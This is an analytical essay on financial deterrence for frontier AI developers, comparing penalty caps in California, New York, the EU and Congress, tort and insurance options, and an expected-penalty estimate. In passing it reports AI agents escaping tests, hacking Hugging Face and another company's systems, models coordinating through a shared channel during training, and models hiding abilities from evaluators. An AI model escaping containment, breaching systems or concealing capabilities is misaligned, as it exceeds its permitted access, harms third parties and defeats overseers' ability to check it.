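SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. At that threshold, its maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. But SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times what California can now impose.

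Legislators cut the penalty caps in SB 53 and the RAISE Act by 90%, whereas EU courts have removed about 12% of the value of the Commission's competition fines. The retention ratio doesn't apply to the legislators' cuts, because no regulator had announced a fine. But the difference suggests that a developer that wants to pay less may gain more from lobbying before a law passes than from appealing a fine afterwards.

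The table somewhat overstates the loss of deterrence, because the duties changed too. SB 1047's largest penalties applied only when a violation had caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows penalties for a missing document even if nobody was harmed. The New York amendments, however, cut most of the penalty and also removed the law's most important prohibition, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

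Caps don't always shrink before a bill becomes law. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added the 3% fine for their providers later.

### Daily fines in Congress

Two of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would fine violators by the day. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September. According to Mills, it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced model. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

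| Penalty for one continuing violation | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum, if it counts once | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill, maximum | $0.25 million | $7.5 million | $91 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, minimum | $1 million | $30 million | $365 million |
| AI Act, maximum for $30 billion in turnover | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |

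A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to stop quickly, which a single fixed fine does not. It suits a case where a developer keeps selling an untested model, but works badly for an escape that ends within a weekend. For a one-day violation, the Schatz–Warner maximum is a quarter of California's. The AI Act's provisions on fines also mention periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but Article 101 sets no rate for them.

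Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to surveys that Uuk mentions. The new Congress could raise or cut the penalties, but if the bills follow the same pattern as the state bills, the first versions may have the highest penalties.

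### The argument over low caps

Supporters of low caps can point out that the state laws mainly require transparency. A late report usually does little harm in itself, so a fine that matches the harm should be small. Publication also lets journalists, researchers and customers put pressure on a developer without the state proving anything in court. In the paper mill study, whether a regulator fined anyone at all mattered far more than the size of the fine.

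The standards are also unsettled. Experts disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the Commission hasn't made clear which incidents count as serious. A huge penalty for guessing wrong could lead a developer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety, or to withhold useful models needlessly.

Penalties are hard to set under SB 53 because developers write the frameworks they have to follow. If breaking a promise could cost $1 billion, a sensible lawyer would advise the company to promise very little. A $1 million maximum lets the company make ambitious promises with little financial risk, but it also gives the company little financial reason to keep them.

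This is a good argument for modest fines when a developer makes an honest mistake about a vague rule, but it is much less convincing when a developer lies. A company doesn't need settled science to know whether it ran a test or is hiding an incident from the state. If disclosing an incident would cost a developer a $200 million contract, a $1 million penalty gives it almost no financial reason to be honest, and publicity can't help if nobody finds out.

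A cap is also only a maximum, so the Attorney General could ask for $50,000 over a late report even if the law allowed $500 million for deliberate concealment. SB 53 has the same $1 million limit for both. The AI Act's single cap is less of a problem because it is high enough for the Commission to fine deliberate violations more heavily than careless ones, provided it chooses to.

Low caps may also reduce the chance of a penalty. A lawsuit against a frontier developer would need technical experts and probably years of work, and could easily cost California more than the $1 million it might recover for a single violation. An Attorney General might still sue to make a point, but one with a limited budget could reasonably choose a different case, and developers can anticipate this.

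## Damages suits, insurance and the limits of what a developer can pay

An Attorney General may decide that a $1 million penalty isn't worth a lawsuit, but people harmed by a developer's conduct can sue the developer themselves. SB 53's cap doesn't apply to their claims, and thousands of them can sue together. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay one such group $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a single violation.

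In principle, damages make a developer pay for the harm it causes other people, because the amount normally matches that harm. But claimants have to prove their case, and the developer has to be able to pay.

### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, offers several kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
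| Negligence | The developer didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Naming a precaution that would have worked |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the injury, however careful the developer was | Persuading a court that building AI models is such an activity |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the injury | Showing that a model is a product, and a defective one |

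Most American accident claims rely on negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, thinks claimants will struggle to prove it. They must identify something reasonable that the developer could have done to prevent the injury, and they can't just say it shouldn't have built the model. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI should have tested its agents on computers with no route to the internet. OpenAI could answer that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

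Strict liability avoids that argument. Weil gives the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a neighbour's dynamite and pet tiger, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took every precaution. Courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that training the largest models qualifies, because few companies do it and nobody knows how to make the results reliably safe. But Weil accepts that courts may be reluctant to treat any software development this way. The rule also concerns physical harm, so it would do little for a company that lost only money or data.

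Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. In many US states, someone suing over a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, which is much the same problem as naming a reasonable precaution.

All these claims require the plaintiff to prove causation. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer will blame the criminal, and may add that a rival's model would have worked just as well. Since January 2026, a developer sued in California can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously, though it can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

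### When the harm is bigger than the company

Claimants may win a suit over harm that exceeds everything the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this possibility weakens deterrence before any accident happens. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

If a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. The other $9 billion in expected harm falls on victims and taxpayers. In general, a company with assets a and a probability q of causing an accident with harm h expects to pay q × a whenever h is larger than a.

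The developer will then reject precautions whose benefit to everyone else is well above their cost. Suppose it can halve the risk with tests that cost $300 million, and reduce it further by delaying the release, which costs another $450 million. The last two columns show the cost of the precautions plus the damages the developer expects to pay.

| Precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
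|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Tests | 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | $0.80 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Tests and delay | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.75 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer runs the tests but doesn't delay. A delay would reduce expected harm by $3 billion, but it would cost the developer $450 million and save it only $300 million in damages.

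Negligence works better in this example. If a court regards both precautions as reasonable care, a developer that takes them owes nothing for an accident that happens anyway, so taking both is its cheapest option. Shavell found more generally that companies with limited assets have a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence. But the model assumes that courts always recognise carelessness. If claimants can prove it only half the time, doing nothing becomes the developer's cheapest option at $500 million, compared with $550 million for testing alone and an unchanged $750 million for both precautions. Weil's worry about proof therefore matters a great deal.

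Negligence law also gives a careful developer no reason to ask whether it should build the model at all, because the developer doesn't pay for accidents that reasonable care fails to prevent.

The $1 trillion figure is probably too high. Most of a technology company's market value comes from expected future profits, and victims can't collect that value once the share price has collapsed. A company can also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests making parent companies pay in some cases, as well as regulating safety directly.

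### Punitive damages and the courts that cut them

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation when a company's conduct was especially bad. Juries have set some of these awards very high, but the best-known ones have shrunk far more than most European competition fines.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The captain had been drinking and had left the bridge before a difficult turn, and Exxon knew he had an alcohol problem. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court halved the award, and in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) the US Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, about 10% of the jury's figure. Interest later added several hundred million dollars.

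The justices decided that, under maritime law, punitive damages in a case like this shouldn't exceed the compensation. They wanted penalties to be predictable, and studies had found that the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensation alongside it.

Exxon had also spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup and at least $1.3 billion on a criminal fine, restitution, environmental restoration and settlements. The final punitive award was therefore roughly an eighth of what the spill cost Exxon, and someone who looked only at the 10% retention ratio would badly underestimate that cost.

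The 1:1 limit binds courts only in maritime cases, but the Constitution imposes a looser one elsewhere. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Utah couple's award of $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that had mishandled a claim against them. The justices held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit might be as low as 1:1 when the compensation is substantial. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

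Utah's judges had defended the original award partly by arguing that State Farm would face punishment in only one of every 50,000 cases. In Becker's theory, a low chance of punishment justifies a bigger penalty, but the Supreme Court said this had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. The Court's limits on punitive damages allow only a modest multiplier. If punitive damages can at most equal compensation, a company pays at most twice the harm, which is enough to deter only if at least half of all victims sue and win.

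### Anthropic's book settlement

The largest damages payment by an AI developer so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book copyright owners. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books it had bought was lawful, but that the claims over pirated copies would go to trial. He then let three authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, and the two sides agreed to settle that August.

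US copyright law lets owners claim damages for each work without proving a loss. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works.

| Basis | Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible award, for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Usual minimum, and the most common award | $750 | $362 million |
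| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic agreed to pay four times the usual minimum but only 2% of the $72 billion maximum. No court had ordered it to pay the maximum, so the 2% isn't a retention ratio.

Estimates of the possible damages were much larger before the settlement. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* put the theoretical maximum above $1 trillion, which would require about 6.7 million works at $150,000 each. According to Law360, Anthropic itself spoke of hundreds of billions, but it was then arguing against the class action and had a reason to stress the danger.

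An award of the full $72 billion was never realistic. The class covered fewer than half a million books, because each needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. To reach the maximum, a jury would have had to find wilful infringement and choose the highest possible award for every book. Even then, judges might have cut the total as unconstitutional. The court gave this risk as one reason for rejecting complaints that $1.5 billion was too little, since a huge verdict could have led to years of appeals and a smaller payment at the end.

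Still, the threat of an enormous verdict gave the authors a lot of bargaining power. Authors Alliance (2025), a group that opposed the class action, warned that the case would force Anthropic to settle before a higher court could consider the legal questions. A 2.1% chance of losing $72.4 billion is an expected loss of about $1.5 billion, so settling could make sense even for a company that expected to do much better at trial.

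The settlement may not be enough to deter piracy, even though buying the books would have been cheaper. It comes to about $214 for each of the roughly seven million pirated copies, far more than most books cost. But buying and scanning millions of books takes time, and a developer in a race might willingly pay $1.5 billion for a head start.

The money also arrived faster than most fines do. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic paid $300 million shortly after the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and owed another $300 million within days of final approval. The rest is due by September 2027. The first instalment was more than ten times what Ireland's privacy regulator had collected from all its fines by April 2026.

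Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes several appeals since then. Two concern which lawyers get paid, so they wouldn't change what Anthropic owes. Another comes from a class member who objects to the settlement itself, which could delay payments to authors.

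The total cost of the piracy could exceed $1.5 billion, because owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement in time to keep their right to sue, and some already have. Damages at the wilful maximum for those works would add $270 million, though that figure is no better a forecast than the $72 billion.

A lawsuit over safety would be much harder to bring as a class action. The authors had a list of books, one defendant that had treated them all alike, and a guaranteed minimum award for each book. Businesses that lose money in an AI-assisted cyberattack would each have to prove their own losses, and the attacker might have used a different method against each one.

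### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The suit also named the company's founders and Google, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Google had rehired the founders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

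In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI had argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's output, but Conway declined to accept this so early in the case.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that the terms are confidential. The court gave the parties in Garcia's case 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

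A secret settlement can cost the defendants a lot, but other developers don't learn how much. They learn only that a judge allowed such a case to proceed and that the defendants preferred not to face a jury. Knowing that may make them more careful with teenagers, just as the mere fact of a fine apparently made the American paper mills more careful.

Causation would probably have been the main dispute at trial. A suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often been reluctant to hold someone else responsible for it. But chat records can show exactly what a chatbot told a user, which is better evidence than most claimants have.

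Families have also sued OpenAI. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued it and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions of the son who killed her. Because the victim wasn't the user, this claim is closer to the accidents people fear from frontier models. It is also harder to prove, because a person's violent act came between the chatbot and the death.

### Weil's plan to charge for disasters in advance

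A developer may be unable to pay for the harm a catastrophe causes, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge the developer for that risk earlier, when a weakness that could have caused a catastrophe causes a smaller accident. The developer would compensate the accident's victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken.

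The $1 trillion developer in the earlier example does not pay for $9 billion of its $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the flaw also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss with $100 million in damage. Punitive damages in the near miss would have to be $9 billion ÷ 0.1, or $90 billion, to make the developer pay for the remaining $9 billion in expected harm.

That is 900 times the compensation. Under the single-digit limit in *State Farm*, punitive damages could reach about $900 million. This would add $90 million to the developer's expected costs, or 1% of the shortfall.

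The Constitution's limits are therefore a serious obstacle. Courts may consider harm that the claimant could have suffered, but *State Farm* bars them from punishing a company for other people's hypothetical claims, and most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people. Weil also acknowledges that present law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to change this. A statute would give developers fair warning, but it couldn't override the Constitution.

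A court would also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award in the example would be $9 billion, not $90 billion. Experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten, and each side in a trial could easily find one who supported its number. Weil argues that refusing to estimate the risk amounts to charging nothing for it, which is fair, but a jury would still have to decide which expert to believe.

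The near miss must also be related to the catastrophe. A chatbot's bad medical advice may not indicate whether the same model would help someone build a weapon. Weil would allow the extra damages only if the precautions that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Otherwise, developers might spend their money preventing embarrassing small accidents and neglect the worst dangers.

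As Weil concedes, the proposal does little if near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the punitive damages would have to be $9 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support AI liability but see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, according to Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. The gap-filling view looks more convincing for catastrophes, where most of the deterrence in Weil's proposal depends on awards that American courts can't currently make. For smaller accidents, liability has the advantage of not requiring a regulator to know the right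 precautions in advance.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company that can't afford to insure a model couldn't release it.

Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a model with a 1-in-100 chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $20 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it has to insure against the full $20 billion, a fair premium is $200 million, which equals the expected harm. The start-up then has a good reason to make the model safer, as long as doing so lowers its premium.

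Shavell showed that compulsory full insurance leads a company to take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful it is. If they can't, the company has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium is the same however careful the company is. It is much harder for an insurer to check whether an AI company's tests would detect a model that hides its abilities than to check whether a factory has sprinklers.

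The law could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets, although this would exclude companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst case. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) treats this exclusion as a drawback of both requirements.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. In the 1950s private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident could cost, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor site must now carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further harm.

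The shared payments give each operator a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. AI developers could pool their risks in the same way, but the cost would be split among only a handful of frontier developers, rather than spread across about 95 American reactors. Developers would also need to show one another how they test their models, which companies racing each other might refuse to do.

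The nuclear cap is also a subsidy, because operators never pay for harm above it. But removing the cap wouldn't necessarily make them pay. Japan's law set no limit on the liability of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, but the 2011 accident there cost far more than the company could afford, and the state had to rescue it.

Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In late 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. That July, Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions.

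Insurers especially fear correlated losses. They can cope with a single large claim, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Although the exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than developers, they suggest that a law requiring very large cover would, for now, effectively ban some models unless the government provided part of the insurance. Some people would welcome such a ban, but legislators ought to choose it openly.

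### What the law provides now

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the case is so technical that the defect or the link is excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

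These rules would help a patient injured as a result of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. If a defect in the model contributed to the injury, the attacker's role wouldn't reduce the developer's liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems.

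A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could be important for frontier models, whose dangers even experts struggle to detect. Under certain conditions, member states can remove it for particular kinds of product.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer losses from someone else's AI therefore still depend on each country's ordinary negligence and contract law.

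The United States has no federal liability law for AI, and senators have proposed opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

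Until Congress acts, state law decides most cases. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 came closest to Weil's approach, because it would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't users and so had the least influence over a developer as customers.

### Does liability slow useful products?

Opponents of strict liability say it would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so any model that does more good than harm should still be profitable.

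This reply leaves out the benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a medical model produces $1 billion in benefits and $300 million in harm, and its developer earns $200 million from it. Society gains $700 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would pay for all the harm, lose $100 million and withdraw the model. A subsidy could solve this, as could a limit on damages for especially useful products.

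Something similar happened with medical implants. DuPont had supplied the Teflon, a few cents' worth apiece, for jaw implants that later failed. It won most of the lawsuits but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence, and in the early 1990s it restricted what it sold to makers of permanent implants. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from such lawsuits. An AI developer that earns a few cents each time a medical app uses its model could restrict sales to such apps for the same reason, even if it expected to win every case.

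DuPont's experience is a good reason to place liability on whoever controls the danger. If a medical app gives bad advice because its maker ignored the developer's warnings, the app's maker should pay. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer should pay when its own model breaks out of a test or helps someone make a weapon, because nobody else is better placed to prevent it. Liability might also delay that model's release, but the delay could well be worthwhile if the developer would rather withhold the model than pay for the harm it expects the model to cause.

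## An estimate of the expected penalty for a frontier AI developer

A regulator can act without an accident or a claimant, both of which a damages suit needs. The evidence on fines is detailed enough to estimate roughly what a frontier developer should expect to pay, using the formula from the economic theory, E = p × F × k × c × d.

This estimate assumes a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic will take in about that much in 2026 if its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter, based on the company's amended stock market filing.

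### The most the law allows

The EU's 3% cap comes to $1.5 billion for this developer, or 11 days of revenue. California's $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53 is about ten minutes of revenue.

The EU cap depends on the previous year's turnover, so it can lag far behind a fast-growing developer's current revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its turnover for 2025 was therefore well below $9 billion. The largest fine the European Commission could impose on it in 2026 is less than $270 million, or about a day and a half of its third-quarter revenue.

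The estimate below assumes that the company had turnover of $50 billion in the year before the decision, which is the year used to set the cap on the fine. If the regulator decides quickly against a fast-growing company, turnover in that year will be lower and the results below will be too high.

### How likely is a penalty?

Nobody knows how many AI safety violations go undetected. Cartels are the best-studied comparison, because they are also deliberate, profitable and hidden.

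Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. They based this on how long known conspiracies had lasted, because if most are short-lived, the authorities are probably catching them quickly.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a method for counting animals to estimate how likely the European Commission was to catch a firm in a cartel. If a biologist marks 100 fish, returns them to a lake and catches ten of them when fishing again, the chance of catching any one fish is about 10%. Ormosi applied this method to 492 firms that the Commission caught in cartels between 1984 and 2005, including 94 that it caught more than once. The estimated chance of catching a firm was below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. Ormosi also cites a separate European estimate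 of about 13%.

These figures are upper bounds because the method can't include firms that have never been caught, which may be better at hiding. Ormosi also can't tell whether firms that disappear from the records stopped colluding or learned to conceal it.

*The economic impact of cartels and anti cartel enforcement* (2014) estimates that authorities detect at most a sixth of the total potential harm from cartels. That total includes harm that the law deterred, so one sixth isn't a detection rate. The paper also estimates that undetected harm is at least twice detected harm, which means that authorities detect at most a third of the harm that actually occurs.

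AI violations could be easier to find than cartels, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to watch and millions of people use their products. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company has a strong reason to complain. Independent researchers, not a regulator, revealed the RubyGems incident.

A skipped test is harder to detect, because there is no co-conspirator to confess and nearly all the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The developer may not know about the problem either. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that OpenAI found out only after they hacked Hugging Face. The AI Office, with about 40 safety specialists, probably wouldn't have found it sooner.

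The central case uses a 15% chance of a fine for the whole violation. The cartel figures are annual, so a regulator that keeps looking for several years would have a better chance of detecting a violation. But the figures are upper bounds, and after detecting a violation the regulator must still prove negligence and impose a fine. The central case assumes that these errors cancel out, which is a fairly crude judgement.

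The low case assumes a 5% chance of a fine, for a test that a developer quietly skips, and the high case assumes 50%, for a violation that causes a public incident. Only 1.3% of European privacy cases end in a fine, but many of those cases are trivial, so even the low case assumes a chance well above that.

### Low, central and high cases

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
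| Chance of a penalty (p) | 5% | 15% | 50% | Judgement, starting from cartel studies |
| Headline penalty (F) | $50 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Judgement, starting from past fines and the cap |
| Retention ratio (k) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.88 | EU competition records |
| Collection rate (c) | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | Collection records; the low figure is judgement |
| Discount for delay (d) | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.90 | Past case lengths; the discount rate is judgement |
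| **Expected penalty (E)** | **$0.2 million** | **$31 million** | **$594 million** | |

The headline penalty is the hardest input to defend, because the Commission has never fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The low figure is 0.1% of turnover, roughly what Apple had to pay under the Digital Markets Act, and the high figure is the full cap. The central figure is a third of the cap, a little below the 40% that Italy's regulator chose for OpenAI. According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a phrase that a developer could cite for a lower fine and a regulator for a higher one.

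The low retention ratio is close to the average for the six famous competition fines, and the high ratio is the long-run share retained, by value. The central ratio is 70%, the midpoint of a guessed range of 60% to 80% for a large, contested fine. None of the cases behind these ratios concerned AI.

A frontier developer is unlikely to leave a penalty of this size unpaid. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, nearly a hundred times the $1.5 billion maximum. The low case allows for a weaker company that runs out of money before its last appeal.

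For delay, the central case assumes a decision after three years, a five-year appeal with a bank guarantee, and a discount rate of 10%. In the low case, the decision takes 4.67 years, the average in abuse-of-dominance cases, and the developer can earn 20% a year on its money. In the high case, the Commission decides in 13 months and the developer pays immediately.

The central expected penalty of $31 million is about five and a half hours of revenue. The low result is two minutes of revenue, and the high result is a little over four days. Both extremes are unlikely because they require every input to shift the estimate in the same direction, but the evidence can't rule out an expected penalty of $5 million or $200 million.

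The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | E with the low value | E with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Headline penalty | $3 million | $93 million |
| Chance of a penalty | $10 million | $103 million |
| Discount for delay | $12 million | $47 million |
| Retention ratio | $18 million | $39 million |
| Collection rate | $28 million | $31 million |

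The estimate depends most on the inputs with the least evidence. The share of fines that survives appeal, which decades of court records document, affects it much less. If courts upheld every fine in full, the expected penalty would rise only from $31 million to $44 million.

### What a few weeks are worth

A developer that releases a model a week early gains the extra revenue that the new model attracts. This is less than its total revenue for the week, which is $959 million for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, because most customers would have kept paying for the old model.

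This probably isn't small. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Most of its revenue comes from charging for the amount of data its models process, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can quickly switch to a better model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) partly attributes the slower growth in the third quarter to Anthropic's models comparing less well with rival models.

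Suppose a new model raises revenue by 20% while it is on sale. That figure is a judgement and could easily be too high, because some of Anthropic's growth would have happened without new models. The company also says that contract discounts and price cuts on new versions together reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

Deterrence also depends on profit rather than revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter. This margin deducts research costs, which a developer pays regardless of when it releases a model, so it may keep more than 15 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. But Anthropic has also been renting expensive computing power at short notice, and more sales could mean renting more of it. The table uses margins of 15% and 50%, the second of which is a guess.

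| Weeks gained | Extra revenue | Profit at 15% | Profit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $192 million | $29 million | $96 million |
| 2 | $384 million | $58 million | $192 million |
| 4 | $767 million | $115 million | $384 million |
| 6 | $1,151 million | $173 million | $575 million |

The central expected penalty of $31 million roughly equals the profit from releasing a week early at the lower margin, or just over two days early at the higher one. After subtracting that penalty, a developer that skips six weeks of tests would still gain $142 million at the lower margin or $544 million at the higher. Only the high case, which assumes the maximum fine and an even chance of having to pay it, would remove the profit from releasing six weeks early at both margins.

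These profits stop when the rival's model or the properly tested version would have arrived. In a race, an early release might also win customers who stay for years, or produce data and money that help with the next model, so the true gain could be several times higher. The gain would be lower if customers distrusted a hurried release.

### Costs besides the fine

A regulator can also keep a model off the market. The United States did something close to this in June 2026, although as a national security measure rather than a penalty. Three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government banned all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, DW reported,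 and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter after the shutdown. But few customers could have grown dependent on Fable 5 in three days, so a ban on an established model might cost far more.

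Suppose the EU bans the new model for four weeks and European customers go back to the old one. If a fifth of the developer's sales are in the EU, it loses $77 million in profit at the 50% margin. The table below assumes that one penalty in five comes with such a ban, which makes the chance of a ban 3%.

Reputational losses could be much larger. In the study of British financial firms, they averaged about five times the fine and compensation combined, but there were none when the victims were outsiders. At five times $500 million, the loss would be $2.5 billion. But the fines in the study averaged a fraction of a percent of a company's value, and the firms were very unlike AI developers, so the multiple is a weak basis for an estimate this large.

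Damages depend on the accident, so the table assumes that an early release has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm and that victims would recover half of it. It also assumes that reputational losses and damages both come after three years.

| Cost | Amount if it happens | Chance | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $500 million, before reductions and delay | 15% | $31 million |
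| Four-week EU ban on the new model | $77 million | 3% | $2 million |
| Damages | $2.5 billion | 1% | $19 million |
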